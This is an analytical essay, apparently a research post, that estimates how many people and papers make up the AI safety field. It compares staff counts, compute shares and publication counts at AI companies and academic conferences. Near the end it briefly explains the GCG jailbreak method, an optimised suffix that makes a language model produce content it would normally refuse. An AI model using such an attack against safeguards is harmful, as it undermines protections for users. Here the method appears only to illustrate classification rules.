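It is unclear how many fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that were true of every programme, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, which seems unlikely because MATS is unusually prestigious and shorter or remote programmes probably lead to fewer jobs. The overview describes a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, which makes organisations very selective about hiring juniors. But if even a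 quarter of the fellows found full-time research jobs, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs, enough to roughly double McAleese's technical total in a year.

The overview found no newer headcount to check this against. It treated the 2023 estimate from 80,000 Hours as the latest high-quality one, and listed a reliable count of everyone working full-time on AI safety in 2026 among the figures most in need of publication.

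## Staff counts and paper counts inside the leading AI companies

Large AI companies employ safety researchers and publish safety papers, so staff counts and paper counts can be compared within the same organisations. Safety staff made up about 3% of the workforce at four leading companies in March 2026, by one estimate. Safety and reliability papers made up about 15% of the generative-AI papers from five companies, by another. The two estimates cover different companies and define safety differently, but much of the gap is probably because most employees don't write papers and companies choose what to publish.

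### Safety staff at four companies

The staff estimate comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, which also ran in Mint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to say how many people they had working on safety, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It found 373 people doing safety-related work, out of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

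Some of the 373 people probably don't work full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, although Olson says they do. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely and included safety "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays for reports of flaws in its products. Someone who reports a single flaw may not be an employee.

The search also missed people, as Olson acknowledges. Many researchers have a general title such as "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai had little evidence that they worked on safety if their public profiles didn't mention it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies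 have an interest in a higher number, but Anthropic's objection is plausible, because someone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests could easily belong to a general training team.

Olson takes the small numbers as a sign that the companies care less about safety than they claim, and points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that guides Anthropic's model Claude. Olson adds that about a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. But these examples show that a very small team can achieve a lot, so a low headcount is weak evidence about results.

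### Which jobs count as safety

Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic is about three times the 40 full-time equivalents on McAleese's list, which came out six months before the column. Growth could explain some of the difference. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026. At a steady rate, it would have grown by about 64% between the two counts. If its safety teams had grown equally fast, McAleese's 40 would have become about 66, still far below 119.

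Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which jobs each count included, although McAleese may also have undercounted the safety teams. Glass.ai looked for the kinds of technical staff on McAleese's list, but also for people who keep AI systems secure or prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health.

| Type of job | Example of the work | McAleese's technical list | Glass.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
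| Alignment research | Training a model to pursue the goals its makers intended | Included | Included |
| Interpretability | Studying how a model reaches its answers | Included | Probably included |
| Trust and safety | Stopping harmful use and protecting vulnerable users | Mostly left out | Included |
| Security | Preventing attacks on models and company systems | Mostly left out | At least partly included |
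| Policy | Advising governments on AI rules | On a separate list | Unclear |

The column doesn't divide the 373 by job, so nobody outside Glass.ai can tell how many people each category added. The effect could be large. Suppose a company has 40 people in alignment and interpretability, 50 in trust and safety, 30 in security and 20 in policy. It has 40 safety staff under a narrow definition and 140 under one that includes all four groups. Security is particularly hard to classify because some engineers reduce a serious risk from AI by preventing the theft of dangerous models, while others do work that most companies need, such as managing staff passwords.

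Policy staff are also a problem for the hand-kept list. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* questioned why it included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But McAleese's technical list includes Anthropic and OpenAI, so the objection applies mainly to governance staff and to xAI.

The percentage also depends on how many other people the company employs. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, it would have had about 3,100 employees when the column appeared, and 119 people would have been just under 4% of them. If the number of safety staff then stayed the same, their share would have fallen to about 2% by the end of September. Many of the new employees may have been in sales. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings in a year, and from 18%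 to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety's share of research staff would be a better figure to compare with papers, but Olson could not get even basic staff numbers from the companies.

### Computing power as another measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work. Reuters journalist Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so splitting such work between the two would give a higher figure for safety.

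The 6% doesn't measure staff either, and safety's share of Anthropic's researchers could be well above it. Training experiments on the largest models can use enormous amounts of computing power with relatively few people, while much interpretability research needs only small models. Anthropic's spending on safety is unknown. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company's draft prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no amount.

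### Eighty papers in two and a half years

The most careful count of safety papers from the three leading companies is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). It covers papers on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It excludes technical tools for governance, responses to problems in systems already on the market, and the use of AI to strengthen defences elsewhere, for example against cyberattacks.

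Delaney and colleagues went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and searched arXiv for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read the titles and abstracts, turned to the full paper when unsure, and used a language model to check their categories. They ended up with 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

| Category | Papers |
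|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

Eighty papers in 31 months is about 31 a year. McAleese lists 55 technical researchers at the same three companies in 2022 and 85 in 2025, so the companies published roughly one safety paper a year for every two or three researchers. This is far below the rate of fifteen or more papers a year per researcher that results from dividing ETO's article count by McAleese's 600 researchers. A broader definition of a safety paper would raise the companies' rate, but many of the researchers' results may never have become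 papers.

The total also depends on the search. The think tank IAPS, which published the study, originally reported a total of 61. Delaney and colleagues then found that faulty code had excluded relevant arXiv papers, and corrected the total to 80.

The dataset still lacks other papers. In the comments on a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, a reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that about half of it was missing. A coauthor of the study replied that most of the papers the reader listed had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website. The coauthor declined to add them because correcting the data for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

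The reader also pointed out that the dataset included "Circuit Updates", a series of progress reports from Anthropic, but not comparable blog posts from Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues had let each company decide what to call a paper, and Anthropic's website used that word for the updates. Companies with a looser definition of a paper therefore seem more productive. The reader also thought the human-feedback category was very wide, covering almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" something.

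Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their data cannot show what share of a company's research is on safety. They wanted to know which kinds of safety work the companies neglect, to help governments and philanthropists decide what to fund.

### Shares of company publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the share of each company's research that was about safety. A program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

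Anthropic's safety share fell over time, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly but stayed below the other two. Finke found Anthropic's fall most surprising, and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Anthropic's 86 posts amount to about 17 a year, so if half of its work were on safety, chance alone could easily move a single year's safety share by 12 percentage points. OpenAI's 59 posts amount to only about six a year, which raises that figure to 20 points. Fitting a curve reduces this noise by combining neighbouring years, but Finke notes that the companies' 90% confidence intervals still overlap or nearly do.

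Rounding adds another error. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the count would be zero, although the expected number would be about four. Titles can also be uninformative. Few people outside the field would guess that "Circuit Updates" is about interpretability.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* missed some of Anthropic's safety work. A reader noticed that the company publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the program hadn't searched. This omission makes Anthropic's safety share too low, and it could also explain part of the decline if the company gradually moved more of its safety posts there. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog's posts.

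Strauss and colleagues use a broader definition and reach a larger count of 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A table in the study lists 2,157 corporate papers as "all generative AI", but the study's total of 9,439 papers is correct only if that row excludes the safety papers. The companies therefore published 2,540 papers in all, and the safety share is 15%. The same calculation gives 12% for the six universities.

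### Why the share of papers differs from the share of staff

Papers and staff would give the same safety share only if safety researchers and everyone else published at the same rate. If s is safety's share of staff, p the number of safety papers per safety employee, and q the number of other papers per other employee, then

safety's share of papers = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − s) × q).

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety. The safety researchers publish 50 papers a year and the others publish 90, so safety makes up 10% of the researchers but 36% of the papers. If the company then becomes more secretive about its other research and publishes only 45 of those 90 papers, safety's share of papers rises to 53%, while its share of researchers stays at 10%.

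The published figures, 3.4% of staff and 15% of papers, suggest that safety employees publish about five times as many papers per head as their colleagues. That is believable, since many of those colleagues work in sales, operations or product engineering. But the ratio is only rough, because the 15% figure comes from an earlier period and includes Meta and Microsoft but not xAI.

Secrecy about capabilities probably has the strongest effect among researchers. One commenter on Finke's analysis argued that the companies rarely publish work that would improve their best language models, so nobody can tell from public data how much of their research on those models is about safety. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter seems more likely to be right about commercially valuable methods, since competitors could copy them. This secrecy makes safety's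 share of papers higher than its share of research staff.

Companies also have reasons to withhold safety research, which pushes the estimate down. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety technique may make a model more capable and so help competitors. Publishing a defence against misuse can teach attackers how to get around it, while interpretability results are relatively harmless to release. Some teams may not want to spend time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues add that companies may avoid publishing findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. Trust and safety staff are especially likely to be missing from paper counts, because much of their work is running a service rather than producing research.

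Google DeepMind's papers on scientific subjects lower its safety share further. The company can publish work on biology or physics without revealing how it builds its language models, and it does more of this work than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its low safety share in Finke's data therefore doesn't show that it puts less effort into making its language models safe.

A blog can distort the safety share in either direction, since a company may use it to advertise safety work or new products. Finke suggests that Anthropic's safety research may have kept pace while the teams behind products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, became more vocal. Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's safety index a much better measure than counting posts. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and placed it first in five of six areas. The grades cover transparency, governance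 and technical research, among other things, so Anthropic could come first even if the safety share of its publications had fallen.

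## Why paper counts and researcher counts differ

Selective publishing separates papers from staff inside a single company. Across the whole field, the gap between tens of thousands of articles and about 600 researchers also depends on how many people write each paper, how long they spend on it, and which papers count as safety. Multiplying three numbers turns a paper count into FTEs:

FTEs = papers per year × authors per paper × share of a year each author spends on a paper.

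If 100 papers appear in a year and each has five authors who spend a tenth of the year on it, the papers represent the work of 50 full-time researchers.

### Turning papers into full-time researchers

Five authors per paper is a reasonable round figure. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 4.75 authors on computer science preprints posted to arXiv from 2023 to 2025. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) gives 4.6 for computer science in 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the median number of authors on AI conference papers from 2020 to 2024 in each of five subfields, and those medians average 4.4.

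The time each author spends on a paper is much less certain. We assumed a tenth to a fifth of a year, and two figures suggest that this is about right. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of AI conference papers by the number of university faculty in the field and gets more than 4.5 papers per person a year. Someone who wrote that many and did nothing else could spend at most 22% of the year on each, and most faculty also teach. The average author in the arXiv data appears on 2.36 computer science papers a year. At a tenth to a fifth of a year each, these would take 24% to 47% of the author's time, which is plausible for a group that includes students taking courses and engineers who mainly build products.

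The table applies the same assumptions to a narrow and a broad count of safety papers.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2025 | ETO, yearly average for 2019–2024 |
| Papers a year | 1,282 | about 9,300 |
| Authors per paper (assumed) | 5 | 5 |
| FTEs at a tenth of a year per author | about 640 | about 4,650 |
| FTEs at a fifth of a year per author | about 1,280 | about 9,300 |

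McAleese's 2025 list has 604 technical FTEs. The narrow count gives one to two times that number, and the broad count gives eight to fifteen times. The broad figure is probably too low for recent years because it averages over six years of growth. If ETO's total rose by a third each year, as it did in the earlier releases, about 17,000 of the articles came out in 2024, which would represent 8,500 to 17,000 FTEs.

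A wrong guess about how long authors spend on each paper could easily explain the gap between the narrow count and the list, but not the gap between the broad count and the list. With five authors per paper, 604 people would have spent an average of about five weeks each on a paper to write 1,282 papers in a year, but only about three working days to write 9,300.

The counts differ mainly because people include different papers, and the biggest reason for that is probably that they define safety differently. ETO counts as safety much work that Silva and Oduro class as ethics or reliability.

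But ETO also searches a much larger collection, with roughly 300,000 AI articles a year compared with 20,160 papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences in 2025. Safety makes up about 3% of both collections over their six-year periods, so narrowly defined safety work seems to be much more concentrated at the conferences than in AI research in general. Applying the narrow definition to a random sample of ETO's articles would show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the collection's size.

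### How fragile the assumptions are

The narrow count depends heavily on the share of a year each author is assumed to spend on a paper. It falls to about 320 FTEs at 5%, half the number on McAleese's list, and rises to about 1,900 at 30%.

The number of authors on a paper is also connected to the time each one spends on it. According to Li and colleagues, the average arXiv computer science paper had 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. If five people now share work that three used to do, each spends less time on it. Assuming that each author spent the same share of a year on a paper in both periods would make the labour per paper appear to have risen by 80%, even if it had not changed.

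Accepted papers also represent only some of the work. The three machine-learning conferences in the AI Safety Research Tracker accept 20–30% of submissions. Researchers often revise and resubmit rejected papers, but some projects are never published. The calculation leaves out the time spent on those projects unless the share per accepted paper allows for it.

The number of researchers implied by a paper count also depends on whether they are established authors or newcomers. Li and colleagues also divided each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a five-author paper gets credit for a fifth of a paper. In 2025, authors who had also been active in 2021 averaged 0.99 papers on this measure, while newcomers to arXiv computer science averaged 0.33. The 1,282 safety papers would be a full year's output for about 1,300 of the established authors or 3,900 of the newcomers. Many of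 these people do other work, so the number of FTEs would be lower in both cases.

### Has AI assistance raised output per researcher?

If AI tools help the same people write more papers, the number of papers will rise faster than the workforce, and the calculation will have to assume that each paper takes a smaller share of a researcher's year. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who adopted language models posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv (excluding the core AI fields), 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN.

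The study treated the first month in which a detector flagged one of a researcher's abstracts as the month of adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this rule can create a false increase. Someone who submits five papers in a month has more chances of being flagged than someone who submits one. The month of "adoption" therefore tends to be busy, while the month before it, which by definition has no flagged papers, tends to be quiet. Renault and colleagues found a similar rise when they flagged papers at random, used neutral keywords, or used data from before ChatGPT.

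*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the same team, reports tests that avoid this problem. The team identified LLM users from their 2023 papers and found that their output was 17% or 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so a general rise in submissions could account for some of the increase. A separate test with a deliberately cautious control group found a rise of only about 7%.

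Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that language models caused any of these increases, since people who choose to use them may differ from those who don't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the research has not established how much of the link is causal. Any effect may also have changed in size since 2024 as the models improved.

Li and colleagues' data suggest that recent growth in computer science papers comes mostly from more authors rather than more papers per author. Between 2022 and 2025, the rise in the number of authors accounted for 99% of the growth in arXiv papers when credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, and 91% when the first author gets all the credit. Researchers who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, but a large influx of newcomers with fewer papers kept the overall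 average almost the same.

AI may have contributed to that 41%, but so may ordinary career progress, as people gain students and collaborators. Even if AI caused the full 41%, it would explain little of the eightfold rise in Silva and Oduro's safety papers between 2023 and 2025.

### Most safety authors appear once

Roytburg and Miller sorted the authors in their conference data by the type of papers they had written.

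| Papers written | Authors | Authors with two or more papers | Share with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Ethics only | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| Total | 20,690 | 4,564 | 22% |

Of the 9,634 authors with only safety papers, 8,401 appear on just one paper. If each of them spent a tenth to a fifth of a year on that paper, their work over the six years would average 140 to 280 full-time equivalents. A list of thousands of authors can therefore represent about as much work as a list of a few hundred full-time staff.

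The figure of 1,233 probably understates the number of regular safety authors. A researcher with ten safety papers counts as mixed if one of them also matches an ethics keyword, which is more likely the more papers someone writes. Including all the mixed authors with at least two papers raises the total to 3,561, but some of them mainly work on ethics.

Many of the one-time authors may also still be working on safety. Someone whose first paper came out in 2025 had little time to publish another, and the data exclude 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. The data also exclude preprints, journals and company reports, where a regular researcher might publish most of their work.

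High turnover is normal in computer science too. Li and colleagues found that 56% of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025. About three-quarters of the newcomers from 2010 to 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many were experienced researchers. A one-time safety author may similarly be an established researcher in a neighbouring field who did one safety project.

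### Papers with a known safety organisation behind them

The AI Safety Research Tracker linked paper counts to organisations by searching the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement of support or a passing mention.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to a known organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. (The developers found 999 safety papers for 2026 but could not retrieve the full text of 45.) Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting point, but the totals for all years also suggest that the share of linked papers fell. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers were linked, including around a third of those from before 2026. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of linked papers rose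 from 5 to 150, and the number of unlinked papers rose from 4 to 804.

The search misses organisations that aren't on the list and acknowledgements deep in an appendix. The developers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and that including them would raise the 2026 share by only a percentage point or two.

The method can also overstate the contribution of safety organisations, because one co-author or one grant is enough to link a paper to them. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, but the developers judged that the company led only 42. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of safety research, is credited in 120 papers, and many of its grants may have gone to academics who belong to no safety organisation. Staff at safety organisations therefore probably did less than 16% of the work behind the 2026 papers.

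The narrow count implies 640 to 1,280 FTEs, close to the 604 on McAleese's list, but the two seem to describe mostly different people. If 16% of the work came from known organisations, those organisations contributed only 100 to 200 of the FTEs behind the papers. Delaney and colleagues' figures for three companies also suggest this. At one safety paper a year for every two or three researchers, the people on McAleese's list would write 200 to 300 papers a year, leaving about 1,000 of the 1,282 for everyone else.

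Adding the outside authors to the list would give a technical field of roughly 1,100 to 1,700 FTEs under a narrow definition. This estimate is rough because it depends on all the assumptions about authors and time. It may also count some people twice, since McAleese included about 130 FTEs at university groups that may not have been on the tracker developers' list.

### Work that each method misses

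The two methods miss different kinds of work, so neither total is a smaller version of the other.

| Kind of work | Count of conference papers | List of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted paper from a university group outside the safety organisations | Included | Missed |
| Company safety research that stays private | Missed | Included if a full-time safety team did it |
| Tests of a model before release, published as a report | Missed | Included if the testers' organisation is on the list |
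| Blog post by a researcher at a safety non-profit | Missed | Included |
| Blog post by an independent researcher | Missed | Mostly missed |
| Safety work by an engineer on a general product team | Included only if it leads to a paper | Missed |

Dangerous-capability evaluations are an example. McAleese lists 81 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR combined, but the tracker has only 55 conference papers on these evaluations over eight years. Someone who looked only at papers would greatly underestimate how many people do this work.

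A search for safety organisations will miss university groups that don't use the "safety" label, even though their papers are public.

### Leech's case that academia contributes a lot

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech responded to claims that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety. Those claims mostly covered organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Leech tried to estimate the academic work they left out. He used "AI safety" to mean anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

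The argument has three premises. Direct safety work is small even compared with a single academic subfield. Some work on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer, such as preventing noise from breaking an image classifier. Some work on present systems will also help with much more advanced ones. If all three are true, part of ordinary AI research contributes to long-term safety, and the field is less neglected than the small headcounts suggest.

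Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and estimated the relevant share of their work with a formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Leech then applied an 80% discount, counting adjacent academic work as a fifth as valuable as work aimed directly at the problem.

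As an illustration, if C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%, the relevant share is 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%, or 1,260 of 90,000 academics. After the discount, they contribute as much as about 250 people working directly on the problem. If SL is 1% instead, the result is 25 people.

For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, including 37 he knew to be full-time. A yearly review of safety research for 2019 covered about 110 researchers. An academic contribution equivalent to 250 people would have been larger than either group, while one equivalent to 25 would have been a modest addition. Leech warned against trusting the model's average results and claimed only that the academic contribution was probably at least the same order of magnitude as the direct work.

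He also made several choices that lowered the estimate. He left out industry, academics in other subjects, and the best-known university safety centres, which he counted as direct work. He ignored academia's advantages, such as its many senior researchers who can train students. His example of relevant academic work was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which studied many of the same topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence. McAleese's 2025 list includes that centre with 20 FTEs.

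Readers who replied to Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* mostly accepted that some academic work helps, but several thought he had overestimated how much. One thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on other problems will rarely solve its core problems. This reader gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, and guessed that the direct safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

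That guess implies a discount well above 80%. If 100 people working directly on safety produced 70% of the value and the 1,260 academics in the example produced the other 30%, each academic would contribute about 3% as much as each direct worker. The reader also noted that Leech listed nine relevant academic advances from about two decades, but rated two pieces of direct safety work from 2019 alone as more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across.

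Benjamin Todd accepted the main point but said it applies to most causes. Biomedical researchers, for example, contribute to the study of ageing without aiming to. Academic spillover therefore makes AI safety a lower priority only if AI safety receives more of this help than other causes do. Another reader thought Leech had missed a lot of commercial work, because companies that deploy AI in hospitals and elsewhere have to deal with unreliable models. The same reader thought more than 90% of explainability research did little to show how models work internally.

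Leech later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He wanted someone to replace the headcounts with any measure of progress on the actual problem. The wide range in Hilton's adaptation of Leech's estimate suggests that the size of the academic contribution was still very uncertain three years later.

### Counting a subject or a community

Counting papers by subject makes sense if a result is equally useful whatever its author's motives. A company can use a better defence against jailbreaks whether its inventors worried about extinction or wanted to publish. Titles and abstracts are also public, so other people can check how the papers were classified. An estimate of how many people work on safety at a company is much harder to check.

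Commercial incentives strengthen this case for some problems. In one of the replies, Leech cited Ben Garfinkel's example of a house-cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its makers have to find a better way to give it goals, even if they have no interest in AI safety as a field. Leech added that a solution for weak systems might not work for stronger ones, and that making robots more useful could speed up dangerous capabilities.

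Counting the committed community makes sense if progress depends on people who stay with a problem for years and choose their projects to solve it. Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's data appear only once, and a thousand people who each write one paper can't easily replace a smaller group who keep working on the same question. One of Leech's readers argued that direct safety work mostly advances safety more than capabilities, while mainstream AI research does the opposite or is neutral. If so, a combined count would be misleading even if both kinds of work helped with safety.

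Whether it is better to count papers or researchers probably depends on the problem. Robustness and explainability have large academic literatures and obvious commercial uses, so a list of safety organisations greatly understates the effort spent on them. Counting people in the safety community makes more sense for control and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Silva and Oduro found only 16 papers on those two subjects in six years, and a company has less reason to study a danger that its present products don't pose. The people working directly on these subjects probably account for nearly all the effort.

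## What broad and shifting labels do to measured growth

Whether we count a subject or a community affects measured growth rates as well as totals. In the main counts, growth ranges from about 20% a year to more than 100%.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, fitted curve | Full-time technical staff at safety organisations | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| McAleese, two lists | The same | 2022–2025 | 26% |
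| ETO | Articles of all kinds, under a definition that includes robustness, fairness and explainability | 2018–2023 | 33% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers on ethics and a broad version of safety | 2020–2024 | 38% |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Papers at three machine-learning conferences, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 96% |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers at ten conferences, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 107% |

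*Calculated from the first and last years of each period, except for the 21%, which relies on back-casting.*

The paper count with the broadest definition shows the slowest growth, even though it has the most room for work that only loosely belongs. ETO, which says it tried to capture "everything in the ballpark", has the largest total of any paper count. It averages about six times as many articles a year as Silva and Oduro found in 2025, but its growth rate is less than a third of theirs.

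Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different periods. ETO's 33% figure ends in 2023, just before the sharpest rise in the conference counts. Between 2020 and 2023, safety papers grew by 68% a year in Silva and Oduro's data and by 57% in the tracker's. Using those years closes about half the gap between ETO and Silva and Oduro. The collections also differ, since ETO covers journals and preprints from around the world, while the other two cover leading conferences, where a fashionable topic may spread sooner.

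### Why a wider definition can show slower growth

A small, fast-growing field has little effect at first on the growth of a broad count that includes it. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020. Over the next five years, the number of safety papers grew by 107% a year and the number of ethics papers by 31%. The combined count grew from 352 to 2,495, or only 48% a year, because ethics papers made up 90% of it at the start.

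A filter that lets in a steady surplus of loosely related papers makes the field look too big, and it can also hide how fast the field is growing. This is why safety's share seems to have risen only about fourfold in Silva and Oduro's first screen, compared with thirteenfold after their check.

Measured growth is too high when a rule finds a larger share of the field in later years than in earlier ones. If Silva and Oduro's method had found 40% of the true safety papers in 2020 and 80% in 2025, with the same precision, the real increase would have been about 19-fold instead of 38-fold, or 80% a year. Recall could improve because authors started using the rule's search terms, or because researchers crossed the boundary while doing similar work.

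### More papers and a larger share of them

The number of safety papers depends on how many papers the conferences accept and what share of those are on safety:

growth in safety papers = growth in all papers × growth in safety's share.

| Count | Period | All papers | Safety's share | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2.9 times | 13 times | 38 times |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | 2020–2025 | 3.3 times | 8.6 times | 29 times |
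| ETO | 2017–2022 | 2.2 times | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |

*The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding.*

The ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. If safety's share had stayed at its 2020 level, they would have published 99 safety papers in 2025. That increase would not be evidence of growing interest in safety, because the conferences were accepting more papers on almost everything. The other 1,183 safety papers in 2025 came from the rise in safety's share. In ETO's data, the growth of AI research as a whole contributed slightly more to the increase in safety papers than the rise in share did.

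The share of papers labelled AI safety can grow because new researchers join the field, established researchers change topic, or old topics get a new name. Suppose a laboratory published no safety papers in 2020 and 12 in 2025. It may have hired people to work on safety, moved existing staff from speeding up training to testing chatbots for dangerous behaviour, or relabelled much the same work as safety. All three cases would add 12 to a paper count, but the last would not increase the amount of safety research.

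Relabelling means that authors describe their work as AI safety when they would earlier have called it something else. The people counting can also classify a paper as safety research under their own rules, even if its authors never use the word.

### The robustness rule

Silva and Oduro classify robustness research as reliability if it studies narrow vision models, and as safety if it studies language models or agents. A group that switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore starts to count as doing safety research.

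Silva and Oduro's rules can put papers on very similar attacks in different categories. They class a paper on projected gradient descent (PGD) as reliability research and a paper on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) as safety research. In PGD, an attacker calculates how a classifier's output responds to tiny changes in an image, then adjusts the image step by step until the classifier gets it wrong. GCG uses the same kind of calculation to choose a string of text that, when added to a request, makes a language model produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call GCG a direct analogue of PGD in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks.

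Many researchers seem to have made this move. According to the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), research on attacks and defences has shifted from simple models with well-defined objectives to large, general-purpose language models, where the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A group that switches to language models has therefore changed the problems it studies as well as the name of its work, although it keeps many of its methods.

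The rule has no such effect in the broader counts. Roytburg and Miller include robustness research on any type of model, and ETO's definition explicitly covers systems that face malicious inputs, so a researcher who moved from images to text was already in both counts.

The tracker is a partial check because its definition counts resistance to deliberate attacks as safety, even for image classifiers. It still shows growth of 96% a year, which suggests that the robustness rule isn't the main cause of the rise. But the tracker found only 26 safety papers in 2020, when researchers had been attacking image classifiers for years, so its language model may have left out much of that work despite the definition.

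### Interpretability under old and new names

Silva and Oduro also divide research on how models work between reliability and safety. They usually count explanations of a narrow model's individual decisions as reliability, but they count general insight into how models represent things or reason as safety. A researcher who switched from making heat maps of the pixels an image classifier relied on to tracing how a language model continues a pattern would therefore join the safety count.

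In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how the label "mechanistic interpretability" spread through this area. Chris Olah coined the term, first using it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of a vision model's internal circuits from the heat maps then common in computer vision. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining the insides of neural networks since at least 2016 and had a popular workshop by 2018. When people motivated by AI safety began to study language models, they often reinvented the NLP researchers' methods and rediscovered their findings.

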